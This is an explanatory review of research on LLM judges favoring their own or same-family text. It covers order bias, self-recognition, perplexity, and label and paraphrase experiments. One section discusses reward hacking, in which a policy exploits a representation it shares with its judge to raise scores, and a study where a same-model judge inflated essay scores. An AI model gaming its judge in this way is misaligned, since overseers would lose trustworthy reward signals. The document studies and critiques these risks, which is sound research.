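# Can a language model predict a judge from its own family by recognizing its own writing?

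## Policies, judges and the question of prediction

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers also use these models to grade answers, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". One model, the *policy*, answers a question, and another, the *judge*, reads the answer and scores it. When developers use the scores for training, they train the policy. The two models are very often closely related, and sometimes they are the same model with different prompts.

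That overlap raises the question of whether a policy can tell better than an outsider which answers will score well. It might, if it can recognize its own writing and its judge favors that writing. Some researchers take this possibility seriously. Others think the judge's preference is a shallow response to familiar wording, or mostly a by-product of judges getting hard questions wrong.

### Scoring one response, or choosing between two

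Human ratings of open-ended answers are slow and expensive, and no simple rule can grade a travel blog post. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters. Its judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

In single-response judging, the judge reads a question and one answer, writes a short explanation and ends with a rating, typically from 1 to 10. If the task is to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue, a judge might give a 6 to an accurate answer that uses the word "wavelength". An evaluation averages that rating with others, while training uses it as a reward. One of the baselines in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) rescales the 1–10 rating to 0–1 and uses it directly to update the policy, which makes highly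 rated kinds of answer more probable. Some judges return only a yes or a no. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for example, one prompt instructs the judge to return 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. Such a judge's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts as right.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one, or declares a tie. If a user asks for a three-sentence summary and response A has three sentences while response B has seven, the judge should pick A. Turning such choices into a training reward takes one more step. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound, samples *K* reasoning paths for one question, compares each path with every other, and averages the results:

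$$R(s^{(k)}) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r(s^{(k)}, s^{(j)})$$

If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, a path that beats two of its three rivals scores 2/3. The method weights this score and adds it to a separate reward for the final answer, so that it can distinguish paths that the answer check alone would score equally.

In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Single ratings can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to vary more than pairwise verdicts from one judge to another. If they are right, a model that predicts one judge's ratings well may not predict another's.

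### Why researchers show responses in both orders

Pairwise judges are known to show *order bias* (also called "position bias"), meaning that their verdicts depend on which response comes first. In one case, GPT-3.5 and the open chat model Vicuna-13B gave similar lists of advice about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's list as more detailed when it came first, but rated Vicuna's as more detailed when Zheng and colleagues swapped the two. On a set of deliberately similar answer pairs, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in both orders only 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 24%.

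Later judges also have this problem. Across 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similar problem in single-response judging, where the order of the criteria listed in a prompt can bias the scores.

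Verdicts that change when the responses are swapped may just reflect indecision. *Judging the Judges* (2024) checks for this by repeating the comparison in the same order and measuring how stable the verdict is. Arithmetic also limits how much simple indecision can explain. If a judge picks its preferred response with a fixed probability *p* each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of judges from four model families and found that 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order was swapped, with Google's Gemma 2 reaching 78.8%. These rates are too high for that kind of indecision, but they are possible if a judge picks whichever response comes first with probability *q*, because its two verdicts then name different winners with probability *q*² +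 (1−*q*)². Gemma's rate fits a *q* of about 0.88.

The standard remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if a response won both times, and otherwise called it a tie. Others average the two results. When the verdict flips, both methods remove any genuine preference for one author's text along with the order effect.

Order bias can also make prediction accuracy misleading. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' panel chose the first response about 78% of the time, so a forecaster who always guessed the first response would have been right that often without knowing anything about authorship, style or quality.

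### Why the judge is often a relative

A *model family* is a developer's line of models that share architecture, data or ancestry, such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in its 7B and 72B sizes (7 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network). Developers pick judges from the policy's own family partly for convenience. *AudioRSI* uses a copy of the policy's weights as the critic, so it needs no outside judge and the critic's standard stays close to what the policy can do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives another reason, based on tasks with no easy check, which used to require a separate reward model and a lot of human labeling. When the policy judges these tasks itself, it can apply its reasoning ability to the scoring and needs only a small set of human labels.

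Three kinds of relationship hide under the phrase "same family", and they matter differently for prediction.

DeepSeek-V4 uses the same network as policy and judge, and training improves its ability to generate and judge answers together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar approach for its predecessor, in which developers used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Voting raised the model's average score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6.

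A judge can be an earlier or differently tuned copy of the policy. DeepSeek-V3's developers also built a reward model from its fine-tuned checkpoints. Such a judge shares the policy's ancestry but has since been trained differently. Many judges that begin as identical copies become earlier copies too, because the policy changes with every update while the judge stays frozen.

A policy's larger sibling may be chosen as judge simply because it may judge better. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a method for teaching a model to write code that reproduces a chart, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy. With the same 7B model as judge, the policy's high-level score on a chart benchmark rose from 78.6 to 82.6, but its low-level score fell from 84.8 to 81.0, perhaps because the small judge made mistakes. With the 72B sibling as judge, the high-level score was 83.7 and the low-level score was 84.3.

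Real pipelines mix these cases. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge for some of Qwen3's training. This judge was a generation older than the policy and larger than most sizes of Qwen3. It also had a reference answer to compare against, which should leave less room for its own preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes nearly the same three cases (same model, inheritance, same family) for a related problem. There, the judge's relative wrote the policy's training data, and the policy itself may come from another family.

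Strictly speaking, a judge reads text that it could have written itself only when it is the same model as the policy. A 72B judge that scores a 7B sibling's answer is reading another model's text, even if that text resembles its own.

### Recognition, self-preference and family preference

*Self-recognition* is the ability to tell one's own text from other authors' text at better than chance. The term does not imply that the model has a concept of itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, whose experiments first linked recognition to preference, say this explicitly in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They add that a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it.

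*Self-preference* is a judge's support for text that the same model wrote, beyond what the text's quality justifies. A strong model that picks its own answer because it is better is not biased, so measuring self-preference requires an outside standard of quality. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. They concluded that their data could not settle whether the bias was real. *Harmful self-preference* means that a judge chooses its own response when the other one is objectively better, such as when it picks its own answer that 17 × 6 is 112 over another answer of 102.

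*Family preference* is how much more a judge favors text by other models of its family than judges from other families favor the same text. The definition compares judges because a good model wins often whoever is judging.

An invented example shows how the three can differ. A 7B judge receives 100 pairs of news summaries, each pair so evenly matched that human readers split 50–50.

- *Recognition alone.* When researchers ask which summary the judge wrote, it is right 90 times. When they ask which is better, it picks its own 50 times. It also treats its 72B sibling's summaries just as outside judges do.
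- *Self-preference alone.* The judge identifies its own summary only 50 times, which is coin-flipping, but calls it the better one 65 times. It gives its sibling no extra support.
- *Family preference alone.* The judge neither identifies nor favors its own summaries. But when the 72B sibling's summaries meet a rival's, it picks the sibling 60 times, while judges from other families pick the sibling 50 times.

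### Likelihood and perplexity

If a judge can favor its own text without recognizing it, something else has to produce the favor. The leading candidate is how predictable the text is to the judge. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Given a finished text, researchers can read off the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually appears. This is the text's *likelihood* under that model. Longer texts have smaller likelihoods simply because they multiply more numbers together, so the usual practice is to average the logarithms over the *N* tokens. *Perplexity* turns that average back into a more readable number:

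$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Take two four-word sentences, with each word as one token and invented probabilities.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Product | Mean log | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | The (0.4) | bill (0.5) | passed (0.5) | narrowly (0.625) | 1/16 | −0.69 | 2 |
| Sentence B | The (0.4) | bill (0.5) | squeaked (0.03125) | through (0.625) | 1/256 | −1.39 | 4 |

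A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. The sentences mean much the same thing, but one surprising verb doubles the perplexity.

These values are plausible. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each response was to their judges. Text from the judge's own family had a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), while text from other families had a mean of −1.38 (a perplexity of about 4).

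Text that a model generated is *on-policy text* for that model. It tends to have low perplexity under the model, since models mostly sample tokens to which they assign high probability. But perplexity doesn't reliably identify a model's own text. A stock phrase from a human-written press release can have very low perplexity, and a model sampled at a high temperature can generate sentences to which it assigns low probability.

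### The claim in four links

The idea that a policy has inside knowledge of a related judge is really a chain of separate claims:

1. The policy can tell its own text from other authors' text.
2. The judge favors text because it recognizes the text as its own, and not merely because the text is good or predictable.
3. The favor extends across the family, to text by earlier copies and siblings.
4. The policy can use this to forecast the judge's scores better than general knowledge of quality allows.

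If one link fails, the others may still hold. If judges favor predictable wording and recognition plays no part, the policy might still predict its judge well, because it can compute the likelihood of its own sentences and a related model's likelihoods may be similar. If judges favor only the writing of an identical model, inside knowledge would help little in predicting a 72B sibling, but it could still matter when a policy grades itself. It is just as possible that models recognize and favor writing from their own family, but that the policy cannot use this to predict its judge.

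Testing the forecasting claim also requires a comparison with an unrelated model of equal ability that is asked only which response is better. If the policy correctly predicts 70% of its judge's pairwise choices, and the unrelated model's answers also match 70% of them, then belonging to the judge's family has not improved the policy's predictions.

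## The case that recognition gives a policy inside knowledge of its judge

If a judge gives higher scores to text that it recognizes as its own, a copy of that judge should be able to predict which texts will benefit. Suppose a policy writes two equally good summaries of an article, one in its usual phrasing and one in the clipped style of a news agency. A capable outside model would expect them to score the same. The policy can make a better prediction if it can tell which summary sounds like its own work, because an identical judge will recognize the same one and favor it.

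This idea grew out of experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, who asked whether a model prefers a text *because* it wrote that text. They studied judges and did not ask a policy to predict a score.

### Two questions about the same summaries

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7B version of Meta's Llama 2 summarized every article, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers standardized punctuation and initial capitals so that formatting would not reveal the author.

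Each model then saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by a human or another model. In separate prompts with similar wording, the researchers asked which summary the model had written and which it preferred. The model could answer only "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer. They averaged the results over both orders of the summaries, so a score of 0.5 is chance on either question.

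GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by humans and other models with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed close to chance, with mean recognition scores between 0.48 and 0.54. Human summaries were the easiest for all three models to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models. Some of this apparent self-recognition may therefore be an ability to spot human prose.

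The preference scores showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail for preferring its own summaries. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both.

Panickssery and colleagues also showed the models one summary at a time, which is closer to how many training pipelines assign rewards. Recognition dropped for every model. GPT-4 labeled almost every summary as not its own, including those it had written, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 labeled most texts as their own, including the human ones. Self-preference was also much weaker. The researchers measured it by dividing the judge's 1–5 rating of its own summary by the sum of that rating and its rating of the other summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's share was 0.60 against humans but 0.51 against GPT-3.5, which is what ratings of, for example, 4.0 and 3.84 would give.

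GPT-4 may prefer its own summaries because they are better. To check, the researchers collected 900 pairwise judgments from human annotators, who chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 57% of the time and over Llama 2 63% of the time. The paper concludes that the models' self-preference is out of proportion to the differences in quality. This comparison is weaker than it looks because human judgments are noisy.

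If every GPT-4 summary is slightly better but each reader notices this only 60% of the time, a more consistent judge could pick GPT-4's summary every time without being biased.

Their other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that the two self-preference scores for a pair of models add up to more than 1. If GPT-4 picks its own summary in 80% of pairs and GPT-3.5 picks its own in 55% of the same pairs, then both models pick their own summary in at least 35% of the pairs, and at least one of them must be wrong each time. But when Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on these datasets with a matched control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, self-preference fell below zero for both GPT models.

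### Training recognition and measuring preference

Three models are too few to establish a relationship, so the researchers changed the models' recognition ability and measured the effect on preference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples from 500 articles to answer the authorship question correctly, and tested them on the other 500.

Panickssery and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples. Their detailed results support this for GPT-3.5, which reached mean recognition scores of 0.90 on XSUM and 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2's best score after 500 examples was 0.79. Even counting only the pairs where its answer stayed the same when the order was swapped, its accuracy was about 89% at best, so the argument depends mostly on GPT-3.5's results.

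Preference rose along with recognition. These are GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail after different kinds of training on that dataset:

| Training task | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick own summary (10 examples) | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Pick own summary (500 examples) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
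| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When recognition is plotted against preference, the results for all the models and datasets fall roughly along a straight line, although Llama 2's are more scattered. The paper gives no significance tests for this relationship. The effect of training also carried over between datasets. GPT-3.5 trained on XSUM scored 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for preference on CNN/DailyMail.

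The two answers were also correlated across articles, as measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Before training, GPT-3.5 had a τ of 0.41 on XSUM. For about 70% of pairs of articles, then, it preferred its own summary more strongly on the article where it was surer of its authorship. After training on 500 XSUM examples, τ rose to 0.74.

Llama 2 makes this evidence harder to interpret. Its τ on XSUM was 0.73 before training, when it could barely recognize its own summaries, so recognition can hardly explain such strong agreement. Perhaps the two prompts were so alike that Llama 2 responded to them in nearly the same way.

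### Does recognition cause the preference?

Panickssery and colleagues first considered whether the causation might run the other way, with training improving a model's summaries so that it recognized them by their quality. They compared summaries from before and after training, leaving out runs that had damaged the model's writing. The average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even split, so better writing does not explain the result.

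That comparison of old summaries with new ones does not rule out another kind of reverse causation. A model has no memory of writing either summary, so it may guess that it wrote the one it prefers. Its preference would then determine its answer about authorship.

The next possibility was that fine-tuning of any kind moves both scores. To test this, the researchers trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship: length, vowel count and readability. They also trained some to answer at random or always to answer "1". All of these models fell on the same line as the ones trained on recognition.

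This can support the recognition view. If recognition causes preference, anything that changes recognition should also change preference. In the first version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues wrote that a model might recognize its own text by how wordy it is. If so, training on length would affect preference by changing recognition, and length would not be a rival explanation.

But the same result can also count against any special role for recognition. The length-trained GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 on recognition, far below chance, so it usually chose the other author's summary. The most likely explanation is that it kept picking the longer summary regardless of the question. If training on length changes answers to both the recognition and preference questions, training on authorship may do the same. GPT-3.5's preference score of 0.97 could then come from the model repeating its authorship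 answer to a similar prompt, which would reveal little about how an ordinary judge reaches a verdict.

A result in the paper's appendix helps to separate these readings. Researchers trained GPT-3.5 to choose between two XSUM summaries, then had it rate single summaries from 1 to 5. Its own summary's share of the combined rating rose from 0.53 to 0.75 against human text and from 0.50 to 0.58 against Llama 2. With training on control tasks, these shares were no higher than 0.62 and 0.53. A habit of answering "1" or "2" cannot easily explain the increases, so they are some of the paper's best evidence for recognition. Training on CNN/DailyMail examples had a weaker effect, with shares of 0.66 against humans and about 0.53 against Llama 2.

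Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence and say that proving causation would require tools that do not yet exist for examining a model's internal workings. They tested only summarization, and they could not control for quality directly because they had no ground-truth quality labels. They also cite an earlier experiment with short fables in which GPT-3.5 recognized its own writing better than GPT-4 did.

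They claim that models that are better at recognizing their own writing show stronger self-preference. They did not establish that a judge prefers a *particular* summary because it recognizes that summary. They suggested testing this by altering the text to disrupt recognition, and *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) later found that replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference.

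### Swapping the authors' names

Another way to test causation is to keep the text the same and change what the judge is told about its author. Panickssery and colleagues put a label such as "GPT-4's summary" after each text, sometimes with the correct name and sometimes with the two names swapped.

On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46, so both models favored whichever text was labeled as their own. The preferences did not reverse on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either dataset. So a label can override the text in some cases, but something in GPT-4's CNN/DailyMail summaries affected its preference more than the label did.

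Model names also carry reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 blog posts under true and false labels. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without labels, but 11% of the time when they were correctly labeled. A judge that favors text labeled "GPT-4" may therefore be responding to a well-known name.

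*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". The study also removed writing style from the test by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with labeling it as another model's. The effect was the same whichever model had chosen the set. Similarly, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to favor the name of whichever model they currently took themselves to be.

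These results support part of the second link in the chain, since judges favor work they are *told* is theirs. But the inside-knowledge argument requires a judge to work out authorship for itself, because a training pipeline need not label answers with their author. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels, they found no overall self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and after excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a set of selections 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the selections carried a signature that the judges did not appear to use.

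Evidence from ordinary text is somewhat more favorable. In résumé screening, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that two interventions aimed at self-recognition cut self-preference by more than half. Its authors call recognition a plausible mechanism. That level of confidence seems about right, since the interventions could have reduced the bias without working as intended.

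### From self-preference to reward hacking

The claim about inside knowledge comes from the safety argument at the end of the paper about *reward hacking*, where a policy raises its score without doing what people wanted.

A policy normally has only black-box access to its judge. It can learn about the judge from feedback but cannot inspect how the judge works. Panickssery and colleagues argue that this protection disappears if the policy and judge are the same model. Instead of relying on feedback, the policy could optimize directly for the representation of "good" that it shares with the judge. They call the potential for reward hacking "unbounded", even if the policy and judge exchange only text.

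Suppose people ask for vivid essays, and a model has learned to associate vividness with lots of adjectives. A policy and judge built from that model would share the mistake, so the policy could start adding adjectives before it received any scores.

The argument depends on five premises, which the paper does not list separately:

1. *The policy and judge share a learned representation of the goal.* The experiments did not test this. It is a safe assumption for identical models, but less so for a 7B policy and its 72B sibling.
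2. *That representation differs from what people want.* The experiments tested this indirectly, through the human ratings and the cases where two models each preferred their own summary.
3. *The policy can tell that its judge is similar to it.* The experiments tested something related, which is whether a model can recognize its own summaries. No model had to identify a judge from its scores or comments.
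4. *The policy can use the shared representation to predict which answers will score well.* The experiments did not test this.
5. *The policy acts on those predictions instead of following the feedback.* The experiments did not test this either.

The third premise may be unnecessary. If a policy writes whatever it would itself rate highly, an identical judge will tend to rate it highly too, even if the policy knows nothing about the judge. The danger can then arise more easily, but it comes from the shared representation rather than from recognition. An unrelated model trained on similar data might also share much of that representation.

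The comparison with white-box access also overstates what a policy can do. An engineer with a copy of the judge can calculate how changes to the judge's input would affect the score. A model answering a prompt cannot inspect its own weights to do this. It can at most consider how it would rate a draft, so its advantage depends on how well it predicts its own judgments. The term "unbounded" describes a worst case that was not observed in these experiments.

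*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the argument. It used one model as both editor and judge of college application essays, starting from 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge gave comments and a score from 1 to 10, and the editor revised the essay. Human annotators scored the same essays using the same rubric.

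When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. But when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

In this experiment, a judge that was the same model as the author therefore inflated scores only when the two also shared a conversation history. Five rounds of editing put far less pressure on a judge than a long training run does, so similarity between author and judge could still matter more in training. Pan and colleagues never paired an author with a judge from a different model, so their results cannot separate the effect of using the same model from the effect of sharing a conversation with any judge.

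## The case that judges favor familiar wording, and the experiments that test it

A judge could favor its own answers without recognizing them as its own. Its answers usually have low perplexity for it, because models tend to generate text to which they assign high probability. If the judge scores predictable text slightly higher, its own answers will get that boost more often than other models' answers.

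If judges favor familiar wording, a judge should also overrate text it didn't write whenever that text is predictable to it. Familiarity may also explain why Llama 2's answers about authorship and preference agreed so closely in the summary experiments. Llama 2 may have chosen the more familiar summary in answer to both questions.

### Overrating predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that judges favor familiar wording. They used Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared two models' responses to the same query. Eight of the models that wrote the responses also served as judges: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and six small open models (Vicuna in two sizes, Koala, Dolly, StableLM and OpenAssistant's version of Pythia). They showed the judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

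They adapted their measure of bias from research on fairness in classifiers:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival} \mid \text{people prefer rival})$$

A score of 0 means that the judge agrees with people equally often whether they preferred its own response or the rival's. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.945). They preferred the rival's response in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them (0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the highest score of the eight. Vicuna-13B and Koala came next, while Pythia, Dolly and StableLM scored slightly below zero.

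In one case, GPT-4 and a human voter disagreed about two responses to a request to list blue items. GPT-4 had explained that it could not see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 had just given a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own response. Wataoka and colleagues noticed that such disagreements often came from habits like adding a caveat, rather than from factual errors.

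The formula can give an unbiased judge a high score when the judge's own responses win most of the time, as GPT-4's did in 88% of its pairs. For example, suppose a judge is always right and its own response is better in 90 pairs out of 100, while human voters make a mistake in 10% of pairs. The voters will prefer the judge's response in 82 pairs, and the judge will agree on 81 of those. They will prefer the rival's response in 18 pairs, but half of those votes are mistakes, so the judge will agree on only 9. Its score is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, although it has no bias. GPT-4's score of 0.520 is therefore a poor measure of the size of its self-preference.

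To look for a cause, the researchers measured each response's perplexity under the judge, given the user's query. They grouped the pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity, then compared the judge's choices with people's choices in each group. As the difference grew, Koala, Pythia and both sizes of Vicuna shifted toward the lower-perplexity response more sharply than people did.

They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own response from the pairs that did not. For four of the six open models, win rates at a given perplexity gap were about the same in both groups. All six models also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to their own responses than to other models' responses. The researchers concluded that judges favor their own text essentially because its low perplexity makes it familiar to them.

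The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they never tested the familiar-wording explanation on the judge with the highest bias score. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 as stand-ins, and these models also favored low-perplexity responses more than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on the Llama models' own responses, so the results don't show whether these models favored their own text.

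Pythia's results don't fit the theory well. The model overrated predictable text, and its own text was more predictable to it, yet its bias score was slightly negative. Something else in its judgments must have outweighed the effect of familiarity.

Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's choice unexplained. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether judges favor English answers merely because English is more predictable to them. When the multilingual judge M-Prometheus-14B chose between English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still leaned toward English when the perplexity gap was the same.

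### Wording, agreement and belief about authorship

Perplexity depends on a text's content as well as its wording. Suppose a judge has learned incorrectly that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and we measure its perplexity on "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra". If it gives each of the first three words a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.05, the perplexities are about 1.8 and 3.6. The correct answer has twice the perplexity because of the judge's factual error, even though the phrasing is identical.

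A finding that judges favor low-perplexity text can therefore mean two different things, and judges might favor their own text for a further reason that has nothing to do with perplexity:

- *Wording.* The judge favors familiar phrasing. It rates "The capital is Sydney" above "Sydney is where they put the capital".
- *Agreement.* The judge favors claims that match its own beliefs. It picks Sydney over Canberra however anyone phrases it.
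- *Belief about authorship.* The judge favors whatever it takes to be its own work. It picks the Canberra answer if something convinces it that it wrote that answer.

A judge needs to recognize its own writing only if its preference depends on who it believes wrote the text, and only when nobody tells it who did. Wataoka and colleagues studied existing responses without altering them, so their results cannot separate a preference for familiar wording from a preference for answers the judge agrees with.

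### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

The synonym experiment in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, by Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng, comes closer. They began from the recognition view, which Feng had helped to propose. They used QuALITY, a reading test with four-option questions on passages of about 4,200 words. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose an option and gave a short reason. Each then judged its own answer against another model's.

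The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of these pairs, but its answer was correct in 66%. The two smallest models chose their own answers less often than those answers were correct.

Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, so any vote for itself was harmful self-preference. In a separate prompt, they asked the judge which answer it had written. Across more than 6,600 of these cases, claiming an answer and preferring it had a substantial correlation of 0.63. However, a judge may claim an answer because it agrees with the content rather than because it recognizes its own writing.

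Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognized their edited answers less often, and they chose their own wrong answers less often. A loss of quality is unlikely to explain this, because thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference. The same kind of edit also affected judges' choices much less when both answers came from other models.

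Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition. Their results for four additional judges make that harder to accept:

| Judge | Recognition, before → after | Correct verdicts when own answer is wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

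Mistral Small improved the most, although it almost never identified its own answers to begin with and its recognition fell by only about one point. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the recognition figures cover all cases, not just those where the judge was wrong. Even so, one would not expect this result if judges favored their own answers mainly because they recognized them.

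Familiar wording is an easier explanation here. A synonym swap tends to make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, and some detectors of machine-written text rely on this by checking whether small edits sharply raise a model's perplexity. Mahbub and Feng got the idea for their edit from these detectors, so it disrupts both familiarity and recognition.

A smaller test with computer code gave similar results. The researchers changed the style of solutions written by two Llama judges and kept only rewrites that gave the same outputs on every test. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own failed solutions with working ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the style change raised its share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%. Its rate of recognizing its own solutions barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%.

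Rewriting both answers in a shared style also reduces a judge's bias toward its own responses. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias as the gap between the win rate a judge gave its own responses and the win rate a panel of three other models gave them. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' responses in an "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2. A humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's bias from 8.4 points to 5.9. Wording seems to account for a good part of the bias in these cases, though the remainder could come from content or from traces of the old style.

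Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. The resulting models had biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had tuned separately. Shared training data probably made the two models write and judge more alike, so this result is equally consistent with the wording and agreement explanations.

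Comparing texts that are about equally predictable tests familiarity more directly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) did this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that decide whether an output meets a yes-or-no criterion. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs by its average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open-weight judges, they then looked only at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity.

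On code, the ratio in this group was still 1.48. Familiarity does not seem to explain all of that. However, a quarter of the outputs covers a wide range of familiarity, and a judge's own code may still be the most predictable code in the group. On medical chat and instruction-following, the ratios were 1.03 and 0.94, but these judges showed little self-preference on those tasks to begin with.

Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge claimed and 0.72 for outputs it had written but did not claim. This is better evidence for recognition than the synonym results, although a judge may again be claiming whatever looks correct to it.

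### When both answers sound like the judge

If familiar wording were the only cause of the bias, giving the rival's answer the same wording should remove it. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further than it had with synonyms, but recognition and harmful self-preference both rose.

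They concluded that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge instead chooses the one whose content matches what it would have said. This agreement may also explain why the judge identifies that answer as its own.

This result is evidence against wording being the only cause, but the paraphrasing may have changed more than the wording, because a judge may restate an argument badly if it considers the argument wrong. The human annotators checked only the synonym swaps, so they could not have caught bad paraphrases.

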